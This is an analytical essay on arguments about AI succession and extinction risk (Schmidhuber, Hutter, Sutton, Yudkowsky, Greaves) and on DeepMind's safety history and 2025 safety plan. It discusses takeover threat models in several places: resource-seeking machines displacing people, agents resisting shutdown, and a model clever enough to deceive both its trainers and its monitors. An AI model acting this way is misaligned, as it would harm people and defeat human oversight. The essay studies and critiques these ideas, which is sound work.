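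The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, describes someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. This person doesn't hate ants, but the ants drown anyway. Ants as a whole survive because they are small, breed quickly and can live in many places that people do not want. Humans are large, breed slowly and use a lot of land, so large mammals are a better comparison. Large mammals have done badly by Schmidhuber's own measure, total weight, since all wild land mammals together now weigh only about a twentieth as much as humans.

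His argument about conflict is stronger. He told The Hindu that people should fear those who share their goals and have to fight for them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. AIs would have different goals from humans, he argued, so they would fight or befriend other AIs. But two parties can want the same thing for different purposes, as when an engineer needs a valley to generate electricity and ants need it for their nest.

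### Different goals, the same means

This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent with almost any goal has reasons to stay in existence, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and technology, and gather resources, even if it values none of these for its own sake.

Even a machine with a modest goal might not leave humans alone. Bostrom imagined an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, and then to check the checks. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent will continue unless it has something better to do or the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. He noted that humans might be a threat to such an agent and are certainly made of material it could use.

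The argument shows that agents would have a reason to take resources, not that they would always act on it. An agent that cares about people can weigh that reason against the harm to them. Bostrom also thought that competition between similarly powerful agents might change the conclusion in ways that nobody fully understood. This is relevant to Schmidhuber's view because he expects trillions of AIs. Some might restrain others, but they might also take land from people to keep ahead of their rivals.

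Genewein and colleagues call resistance to shutdown a technical problem with known solutions in theory, including one by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that makes an agent indifferent to interruptions. But they say that turning such results into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge. An agent indifferent to interruptions could also still flood a valley if nobody interrupted it.

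### How much of the Sun's light reaches Earth

Schmidhuber's claim about resources is the only part of the reassurance that is easy to check numerically, and it is correct. He told Fridman that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than Earth. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and about 1.7 × 10^17 of them fall on Earth, a ratio of roughly 2.2 billion to one.

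People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. The table shows how many times this would have to double to reach various limits, and how long that would take at 2 per cent growth a year or at one doubling a year. The faster rate might be possible for automated factories that build more factories.

| Power use reaches | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
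| 1% of the sunlight falling on Earth | 6 | 225 | 6 |
| The output of solar panels covering all dry land | 8 | 280 | 8 |
| All the sunlight falling on Earth | 13 | 460 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,540 | 44 |

A civilisation that keeps growing will need more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth after 13 doublings of its power use, and all the Sun's light after 31 more. At that point, if power use doubled every year, leaving Earth its sunlight would delay the machines' growth by only about a fiftieth of a second. Machines would need to care only slightly about people to accept this delay, but they would have no reason to accept it if they didn't care at all.

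The case is weaker for building materials. Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, while the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. The giant planets are much heavier, but they consist largely of gas, and their rock and metal are hard to reach. Machines that needed rock and metal more than sunlight would therefore have a stronger reason to use Earth.

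AIs could also expand into space without leaving Earth. An AI that travels by radio sends a copy of itself, and the original can stay. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gather resources from the rest of the universe to defend that planet. If one in a million of Schmidhuber's trillion AIs stayed behind, people would share Earth with a million of them.

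### Before the machines leave

The table's first rows matter most to people, because machines would start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories are. If they got their power from nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat to the planet, six doublings would warm it nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would add much less heat, but after eight doublings they would cover all the farms and cities. Hutter's outward explosion, in which machines spread through more and more matter, could therefore be fatal to people before it left the planet.

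Schmidhuber could reply that the machines would leave long before that, because space is a better place for solar power. A panel near Earth but above the atmosphere gets about seven times as much light as an average panel on land, because no nights or clouds interrupt it. Lifting a 10-kilogram square metre of panel out of Earth's gravity takes at least 630 million joules. The panel would generate that much electricity in 27 days, or in about nine months if the launch wasted nine-tenths of the energy it used. The energy needed to leave is therefore a minor obstacle compared with building an industry in space that no longer depends on supplies from Earth.

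At first, machines will depend on people to run power stations and repair factories, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate. In his 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Schmidhuber discussed commercial pressure to make friendly AIs. That pressure should have some effect while customers can still choose what to buy. Much later, Earth may be too small to matter to the machines. The dangerous period is in between, when machines no longer need people but still need Earth. People would then be using land and energy that the machines wanted, and might still be able to shut them down or build rivals.

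His reassurance hardly applies to this period. Machines might still be curious about people then, but competition for resources would be at its worst, and he said in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that the availability of resources would help determine which machines became dominant. The period could be very short or last for decades, and it might never happen if factories in space became self-sufficient while machines still needed human workers.

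### Evidence that would help

Researchers could test part of this dispute now by putting curious agents in a simulated world with weaker inhabitants, artificial puzzles and limited land. If the agents kept studying the inhabitants and left their land alone, this would be some evidence for Schmidhuber. If they cleared the land to build puzzle machines, it would support Yudkowsky. Running the same test with knowledge-seeking agents would show whether approximations that real computers can run are as careful as the theory suggests.

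Another experiment could put plentiful resources far away and scarcer ones nearby, where the inhabitants live. By varying the distance, researchers could measure how far an agent will travel before it takes from the inhabitants instead. If Schmidhuber is right, agents will mostly bypass the inhabitants when the distant supply is much larger. If instrumental convergence holds, agents will take whatever is easiest to get, including the inhabitants' land, unless something in their goals counts against it. Seeing agents take the land would be a useful warning, but seeing them leave it alone would be only weak evidence about superintelligent machines, which might recognise a test.

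How industry develops would also provide evidence. If companies find it cheaper to put new computers and factories in orbit while they still need people to build and repair them, Schmidhuber's view will look much more plausible. If they automate mines, power stations and chip factories on Earth first, and those factories begin to build more of themselves, people will have to share the planet with machines that have little need of them.

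## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

People who agree that machines will displace humans may still disagree about whether that would be bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in March 2025. In a discussion with Patel later that year, he called succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the leading form of intelligence, inevitable. He argued that nobody runs the world on behalf of humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

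Patel accepted all four reasons and the conclusion, but not Sutton's advice to feel positive about it. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and said he would want to know which kind of change was coming before supporting it.

In a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) said that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with courage and pride. That doesn't follow, since death is also inevitable and people still reasonably try to postpone it and care how it happens.

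### Which outcomes count as a catastrophe

Whether succession is an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves first considers defining it as human extinction, but finds two problems with that definition. Humans will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. And from an impartial point of view, humans are special because of their intelligence and capacity for well-being, which another species or an AI might also have. She therefore prefers "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". But this leaves out disasters that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, so she also considers a broader definition, the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

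The table applies each definition to four possible futures.

| Future | Early extinction of the human species | Early extinction of intelligent, sentient life | Loss of most of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, conscious machines kill all humans | Yes | No | No, if their happiness counts like ours |
| Machines without feelings replace humans | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they create beings with good lives |
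| Everyone freely becomes a software mind | Yes | No, if the uploads are conscious | No, if the uploads live well |
| Humans live badly under machines forever | No | No | Yes |

Only one of the three definitions counts the first future, in which machines murder eight billion people, as an existential catastrophe, though it would be the worst crime in history. The other two depend on what happens to the future as a whole, and a future full of happy machines could be very valuable. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* reports that Ord, who also defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, has written that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. So a person can worry a great deal about existential risk without objecting to succession as such.

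How far the machines' happiness could make up for the loss of humanity depends on population ethics. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. If machines in the solar system eventually lived eight trillion lives as good as human ones, those lives would outnumber the people they had replaced by a thousand to one, and a strict supporter of this view might consider the replacement a large net gain. Other philosophers judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. On their view, happy machines in the future would not benefit the people who died to make room for them, though Greaves notes that it is less clear what such a view implies about extinction itself.

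Legg has talked more about outcomes he wants to avoid than about which successors, if any, he would welcome. He told Kruel that extinction within a million years was very different from extinction within a year of human-level AI, which is much the same distinction Greaves makes with the word "premature". He mentioned an age of prosperity in his thesis, and he told Patel that people would have to choose an AI's ethics. Both remarks suggest a future in which people are still around, but they don't settle whether he would count a flourishing machine civilisation as any compensation for losing humanity.

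### Whether survivors define the good

After arguing that competition among machines would defeat any attempt to keep them all friendly, Schmidhuber asked in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* which values are "good". He answered, "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values."

The prediction that survivors will approve of how they came to survive is plausible, especially for machines with fixed goals. It is less reliable for beings that can reflect on their past. Many humans regret the extinction of the dodo, and many people whose ancestors won wars of conquest now condemn those wars.

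The prediction also doesn't show that the survivors' values would be right. If slaveholders had conquered the world and taught everyone to approve of slavery, the slaves would have suffered just as much. Or suppose that two groups of machines fight over Earth, one that would preserve its forests and one that would turn them into paperclips, and a lucky shot decides the war. If survivors determine what is good, then whether forests are worth having depends on that shot. Selection favours values that help their holders multiply, whether or not those values are good.

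If "good" only means what somebody values, as Schmidhuber could reply, then the survivors have no special authority, and people alive now may judge the future by their own values. Chalmers did this when he wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster "relative to our values", a passage that Hanson quotes in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. Schmidhuber put quotation marks around "good", so he may have meant his remark only as a prediction. If so, it is closer to a warning than to a reassurance, because it means that human values will not count unless somebody who holds them survives.

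His comparison of AI with the origin of life has a similar gap, because nobody was there to lose anything when life began, though he may be right about the scale of the change. A closer precedent is the spread of oxygen-producing microbes more than two billion years ago, which made animals possible and probably poisoned many of the organisms already living. Even this precedent understates what people could lose, because microbes had no plans for the future.

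In the remarks on organism.earth, Schmidhuber also calls civilisation a "flash" in world history. An 80-year life takes up less than 1 per cent of that flash, but nobody thinks this makes murder trivial.

### Hutter's candidate for a universal value

Hutter left the question of value open but offered some candidates for a universal value, including diversity, friendly AI, and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species (not necessarily humans) that appreciates the universe around it.

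If he is also right that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, superintelligent machines would meet the requirement of consciousness. Their survival could then satisfy this value after the last human had died, provided they appreciated the universe. Understanding the universe would not be enough, because a machine that cared only about paperclips might understand the stars perfectly and see them as raw material.

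Hutter is more confident about machine consciousness than his argument justifies. His functionalism, the view that whether a mind is conscious depends only on how it works, supports the idea that a faithful upload would be conscious. It doesn't establish that every intelligent machine would be, because a machine can reach the same answers as a person in a completely different way. A functionalist could easily doubt that AIXI, which works by summing over programs, would be conscious.

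Schmidhuber goes further and says on organism.earth that conscious, self-aware machines already exist. His account of how to build them starts with one neural network that acts and a second that learns to predict the consequences. Many simple game-playing programs have both, so these two networks alone are weak evidence that a successor would have experiences worth having.

Hutter's value would not make replacement harmless, even if the successors were conscious. It sets a minimum of "at least one" species, which humans and machines together would meet as well as machines alone. His other candidate, diversity, counts against replacement, because losing humans would leave the universe with one fewer kind of mind. An intelligent agent also need not hold either value, since the Legg-Hutter score does not favour any goal over another.

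### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humans decades ago. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take over. He called these machines the children of our minds and thought people should be glad to see them flourish.

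Sutton uses the same comparison. An essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He also said he didn't think human DNA was sacred. In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he says the light of humanity, including its understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans".

The view of machines as humanity's children is attractive in some ways. Parents hope their children will surpass them, and it would be petty to resent a better mind for being made of silicon. But parents don't expect their children to kill them, and societies restrain adult children who try. Children also inherit most of what makes them human and then spend years learning from people. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough anyway, because the Nazis were human, and people who expected the next generation to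 be Nazis would worry about handing power to it.

Sutton told Patel that it was "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. People can choose how to feel about the machines, but their choice doesn't affect what the machines are like, including whether they are conscious or kind.

Sutton had another reason for pride. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust and stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. People can make children without understanding how intelligence works, he said, but they will understand the intelligence they design. That may become true, but developers currently train large neural networks and then struggle to find out how they work, so by Sutton's distinction today's AIs are more like children than designed beings.

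The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compared this attitude to playing dice. Someone who shares many of Moravec's and Sutton's values could still think the gamble is a bad one. Suppose a machine civilisation could last a billion years. Waiting a century to find out whether its founders were conscious would use up about one ten-millionth of that time. Even someone who cared only about the machines should wait if doing so improved the odds of a good successor by more than one in ten million.

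Succession could also be a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, contend that humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be saved from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe humans out, they think a successor that could preserve and hand down humanity's value might be useful. This case is much easier to accept because the machines would replace people who were dying anyway.

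### How easily value could be lost

*Value is Fragile* (2009) gives Yudkowsky's main argument against trusting successors to choose their own goals. He thought that a future whose goals did not come in detail from human morals would almost certainly be dull and pointless. He did not object to a galaxy of strange beings pursuing pleasures he could never understand, but he expected such a galaxy only if things went right.

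Yudkowsky's examples each remove one part of human values and keep the rest. A mind that didn't dislike repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings matched reality might enjoy the sense of making discoveries and falling in love while doing neither. A machine that didn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this last case was possible, and Hutter would presumably say that it wasn't.

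Yudkowsky argued that competition need not weed out machines that never get bored, because an efficient agent needs to explore only until further exploration stops being useful, after which it can repeat its best option forever. He considers human boredom, which makes people seek novelty for its own sake, an accident of evolution. Yudkowsky's puzzle machines could trap even Schmidhuber's curious machines in the same way.

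The argument is strongest against a successor picked only for its intelligence, and weaker against one that people raise on human culture. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard for improving on human morals exists only in human brains, but language models learn a great deal about that standard from human writing. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gave the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, which would be succession without maximising any single quantity. That world might be odd, but it would probably not be filled with paperclips. Still, as with Legg's proposal, a successor could learn what people value without caring about it.

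If value were as fragile as Yudkowsky feared, future humans would be dangerous too, because their values will also differ from those of people today. Keeping the future human would then not guarantee a good future. But if moderate differences in values are tolerable, some machine successors might be acceptable.

### The successionism debate of 2025 and 2026

These arguments became a public controversy after a *New York Times* columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel in June 2025 whether the human race should survive, and Thiel hesitated. According to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), he eventually said yes but added that he wanted people to transform themselves radically. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York that September on how to create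 a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Jan Kulveit suggested in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that ideas favoring replacement by machines spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable is a relief. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong, and fear of AI can also spread for emotional reasons.

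Much of the debate since then has been about what people are proposing. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want new machines to displace humanity from those who want humans to turn themselves into something posthuman, for example by uploading their minds. Torres thinks both lead to the end of biological humans, because posthumans would have no reason to spend scarce resources on people they found useless. Anyone who declined to upload would then be in the position of Hutter's outsiders.

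Others expect humans to survive but lose power. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company didn't prefer permanent human disempowerment, but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it was better than everyone dying. Critics call support for such a transfer of power "handoverism". Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it, but Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that his writing suggests otherwise. Handover resembles the last future in the table, except that its supporters expect people to live well. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe then depends on how much of humanity's potential consists of governing itself.

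### Consent

A simpler objection to succession is that nobody has asked the people it would replace. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may decide things for a whole civilisation. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that even Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

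Sutton told Patel that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments. This is true, but it is a reason to give them more influence. He also said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that AI could displace people from existence but they should not resist succession. If 999 people in every 1,000 agreed to make way for machines, about eight million would still refuse. A voluntary succession would have to leave room for them, so humans and machines would coexist unless those people later chose to die out.

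The usual reply to this objection is that humans will change beyond recognition anyway. Nobody in 1500 consented to the modern world, and as Sutton said, children always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to freeze human nature. But the people of 1500 died of old age and disease, not because later generations needed their land. The objection would be much weaker if succession took a thousand years and happened through people's choices about their own bodies and children. A succession that took 20 years would happen while most people alive at its start were still there to object.

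### What evidence could settle

Researchers can study some of these questions directly. They can survey people to find out how many would accept machine successors, and on what terms. They can also run experiments to test whether capable machines keep seeking variety or settle into repetition, and whether these machines act on the human values they have learned to describe.

Consciousness is harder to test for. A language model can talk convincingly about its feelings because it was trained on so much text in which people talk about theirs. Researchers could train a system on text that never mentions experience and see whether it came up with the idea. It would be striking if it did, but failure would prove little, since dogs may be conscious even though they don't discuss it.

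No experiment can show whether a happy machine's life is worth as much as a person's, or whether the human species matters apart from the well-being of its members. If a perfect test showed that machines were conscious and happy, they would preserve the value Hutter suggested, but some people would still think human extinction a terrible loss.

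## What the views did to the institutions

Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber all held positions in which they could act on their beliefs. Legg cofounded DeepMind, Hutter led a research group at the Australian National University (ANU), and Schmidhuber directed IDSIA, cofounded NNAISENSE and later took charge of AI research at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Many of the things these institutions did that fit each man's view also fit a simpler explanation, such as the need for money. Belief is the better explanation if the institution gave something up by acting as it did, or if similar institutions whose leaders didn't share the belief acted differently.

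### Frightening the job applicants

In job interviews at DeepMind, Legg often told candidates how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could bring. He told TIME that many people found this "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable they were thinking about things far beyond the technology of the day. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. According to CNN (2024), she went through 50 hours of interviews while she weighed the technology's risks against its benefits, before taking the job.

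Ibrahim still talks about the risk in much the same way. She and Legg both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. In August 2026, by then Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, she told Fortune (2026) that the chance of human extinction from AI was "not zero" and that any more precise figure would be a guess. She also thought the company would be irresponsible not to discuss the subject.

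The interviews are good evidence that Legg meant what he told Kruel in 2011, because a company competing for scarce researchers has little to gain from alarming them. But they may also have affected who worked at DeepMind. Suppose every applicant either thought AGI was nonsense, thought it was dangerous but wanted to build it, or thought it was too dangerous to build. If Legg turned down the first group and the last group withdrew, DeepMind would hire only people who thought AGI was dangerous and wanted to build it anyway.

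By 2023, about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, had joined an internal AGI community that Legg started. He described them as passionate about AGI. A company with so many employees like this might be unusually good at noticing a danger but not very likely to stop because of it.

### The conditions of the sale

Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, who became chief executive. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million in the company. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Legg that nobody should go ahead without knowing positively that the machine was safe. By making the introduction, he helped to fund a project that took the opposite approach.

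Hassabis always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In 2012, DeepMind bid for the services of the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two students, but it soon dropped out of the auction, which Google won with an offer of $44 million. Hassabis concluded that his company could not compete with such buyers and would have to sell.

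DeepMind's founders would sell only if the buyer agreed not to use its technology for military purposes and to have an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million.

The founders turned down a larger personal payout, which is the best evidence that their fears affected what the company did. But they also wanted money for research. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Elon Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, and it was doubtful that he could raise enough money without Thiel's support. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) also describes the sale as a way to get a parent company with plenty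 of cash.

These explanations are compatible. The need for computing power explains why DeepMind sold at all and why it preferred Google to Musk, but not why the founders preferred Google to Facebook, which could also afford large computers. The two conditions explain that choice. It is harder to know how much of this was due to Legg, since Metz and colleagues attribute the conditions to Hassabis and his cofounders together.

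### The fate of the ethics board

According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in the magazine *1843*, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. On paper, the agreement would stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Larry Page, the chief executive of DeepMind's new owner, Google, both attended. They had quarrelled a few weeks earlier about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until the best won, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Page therefore brought a view rather like Sutton's to a meeting about how to keep DeepMind's technology from doing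 harm. Musk helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind, before the end of the year.

Outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing anything. In January 2016, Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog post that reproduces a *Guardian* article, says this was the only on-the-record answer the newspaper had received, despite asking repeatedly since the sale. The company would not say who was on the board or what its members discussed. There may be good reasons to keep some discussions of dangerous technology secret, but they hardly justify withholding the members' names.

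DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. In spring 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla (2021). He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and applications. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, was already a member, and Ibrahim was about to join. Both had thought about the risks, but as Google executives they could not provide the independence the founders had asked for.

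The ban on military use did not last either. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers the resignation of Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the company. Turner had tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis now wants the US government to set up a standards body for companies that build the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

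Both conditions were weak because Google owned all of DeepMind, so the people who would have had to enforce them against Google worked for Google. The founders' belief affected the choice of buyer but gave them no lasting power over Google. A standards body with legal authority would at least not depend on the goodwill of the company it supervised.

### Legg's safety work

Legg had more direct influence over safety research. TIME reported in 2023 that he had led DeepMind's AGI technical safety team since the company's early days, when few AI companies had such a team. He told Patel that the company was working on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), process supervision (checking the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer), and governance. It was also attacking its own models to find weaknesses and testing for dangerous abilities, he said.

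These measures were sensible, but by then they were also fairly standard. Legg told TIME that there was nothing special about the methods that made Gemini, the company's main AI model, behave well. Other developers of large models used similar ones, and he thought more interesting techniques might be necessary one or two generations later. His beliefs therefore explain well why DeepMind started safety work so early, but they explain less about how the company made its products safe in 2023, when competitors with different founders were doing much the same.

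Rohin Shah now heads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said he expected people to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already work on the main ones, such as overseeing machines more capable than their overseers. He saw some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over, because their good behaviour before then might not continue. Wiblin pressed him on why success with today's models should be strong evidence about superhuman ones. Nobody can safely test how a machine will behave when it first has the power to take over, so Shah's confidence depends on earlier, weaker systems failing in similar ways.

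Legg also leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. It has much less power than the original ethics board was supposed to have, because its published role is to advise the company's leaders, not to take control of a dangerous system.

### The 2025 safety paper

In April 2025, Shah, Legg and many colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page plan for preventing "severe harm". It divides the risks into four kinds. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment means the AI develops harmful behaviour that its developers did not intend. Mistakes are harms that neither the user nor the AI intended. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AIs, even if no single one is at fault.

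Most of the paper is about misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers would test whether a model had dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, limit who could use those abilities and watch for abuse. The paper proposes two layers of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with other AIs helping people judge answers too difficult for them to check alone. The second is to monitor and restrict the model as one would an untrustworthy employee, so that it can't do serious harm even if the training failed.

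The second layer is a useful addition to what Legg told Patel in 2023, when he doubted that containment would work. The plan doesn't require the builders to make the system ethical at the first attempt. If training failed one time in 10 and monitoring missed one failure in 10, one system in 100 would get past both. This assumes that the two layers fail independently. A machine clever enough to deceive its trainers might also deceive its monitors, and the risk of both layers failing would then be closer to one in 10.

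The plan also assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, so researchers can test their methods on each generation before the next arrives. A jump to superintelligence within days, as Schmidhuber once expected, would leave much of the plan untested when people needed it.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that the paper did not specifically explain how AGI might cause human extinction. That is a fair criticism of a company whose cofounder had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, but the omission matters less in a plan meant to prevent many kinds of severe harm. The paper's neglect of structural risks seems more serious. Hutter's argument about selection among machines is mostly about such risks, as is much of Schmidhuber's argument about owners with conflicting goals. Both arguments apply even if every developer knows how to make its own machines obey.

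### Assuming that alignment works

Soon after the safety plan came out, the company advertised for a scientist to study the world after AGI. The job included research on the path from AGI to superintelligence and on machine consciousness, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a Post-AGI Research Scientist*. In 2026, Legg, Hutter and their colleagues published *From AGI to ASI*, about how AI might develop beyond human level.

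Genewein and colleagues assume that people will solve safety and alignment "to a sufficient degree", even after AGI. They say that this is by no means a given "nor is it a light assumption", and that making it lets them concentrate on the technology. Elsewhere they leave aside how thriving humans fit into a society of advanced AIs, which they call one of the more important and difficult questions about such a society.

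A paper on technology can reasonably limit its subject, and researchers often make such assumptions. But readers should remember this assumption when they see the paper's forecasts, because Legg's own odds from 2023 leave a 30 per cent chance that it will still be false in 2028.

The assumption could also affect the forecasts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that if developers can't control a system, they can't make good use of it for automated research, so alignment failures might slow progress. They put safety last of the seven themes in their research agenda. Its first question is how governments could slow AI down in practice, for example by taxing or prohibiting it. Few companies publish research on how others might restrain them, and the inclusion of this question probably owes something to beliefs like Legg's.

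### Whether DeepMind helped start the race

Metz and colleagues describe a paradox at the centre of the industry, where some of the loudest warnings about AI come from those working hardest to develop it and make money from it. They justify this with the belief that only they can keep it safe. DeepMind's founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world.

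Suleyman replied that he saw no contradiction. He said the technology would bring huge benefits, so the goal was to reduce its dangers, not to eliminate it or pause its development. This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, since people who build aeroplanes may also worry about crashes, but it doesn't address the charge that DeepMind increased the danger by speeding up its competitors. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that the risks Legg acknowledges are large enough to justify halting the development of more powerful AI.

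Legg gave a stronger defence in 2008, when he replied to Yudkowsky that the first group to build AGI had better be a careful one. But this defence works only if the careful group has a good chance of being first and doesn't make everyone else less careful.

Suppose that without DeepMind, the first AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. DeepMind's entry starts a race that raises this to 25 per cent for its rivals, while DeepMind's own AGI would carry a 15 per cent risk. If DeepMind has probability p of being first, the overall risk is

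$$15p+25(1-p)=25-10p$$

per cent. This is below the original 20 per cent only if p is greater than one half. With two equally strong rivals, DeepMind would have a one-in-three chance of being first, and its entry would raise the overall risk to nearly 22 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still do harm by competing.

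The critics' view has some historical support. At least two of DeepMind's main rivals exist partly because people were worried about who would control AI. Musk invested in DeepMind to be closer to the development of a technology he feared. According to *Book review*, he boasted about the investment to Page, which may have helped prompt Google's purchase of DeepMind. Musk then started OpenAI, partly because he was angry at losing DeepMind. Dario Amodei and about 15 others left OpenAI to create Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Google rushed out its own chatbot in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT. More recently, DeepMind's Gemini has alarmed OpenAI, according to Axios.

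However, the auction for Hinton and his students shows that competition had begun before DeepMind was sold. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding for a method of recognising objects in pictures that DeepMind had no part in developing. They would surely have kept spending without DeepMind. DeepMind probably hastened the race and influenced who took part, but it is much less likely that the race would never have happened without it.

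### How Hutter's group turned to safety

Hutter's group at ANU had less money than DeepMind and no product to sell. Its interest in safety grew mainly through papers by his students and other young researchers, who studied how universal agents might modify themselves, tamper with their rewards or adopt the wrong goals. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues listed ANU among the prominent institutions for AGI safety, along with research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. ANU was their own university, but the number of papers supports its inclusion.

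The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, recommended $276,000 for Hutter's group in its 2018 grant round. In the same round, a Yale programme on AI governance received the same sum, and an Oxford project on safe ways to scale up AGI received $225,000. The grant was useful for a small theoretical group, but the earliest of the safety papers came out years before it, so money doesn't explain why the group took up the subject.

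The grant's abstract reveals more about Hutter's own view. It says the Future of Life Institute project, *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), is meant to address "what might be the 21st century's most significant existential risk". The control problem is how people can make a superintelligent agent act in their interests, much as a company's owners try to make its managers act in theirs. The abstract's description of the risk is very close to Legg's ranking of AI as the century's greatest risk, and goes well beyond Hutter's 2012 paper, which described humans losing control without calling it a catastrophe.

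Hutter's grant application named specific gaps in his theory, such as how an agent could explore safely and how to give it human values. He and his colleagues have worked on these problems, which suggests that he was not just writing what the funder wanted to read. Still, grant applicants have a reason to make their subject sound important, especially to a charity worried about extinction, and Hutter wrote only that AI "might be" the greatest risk.

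### The students and their estimates

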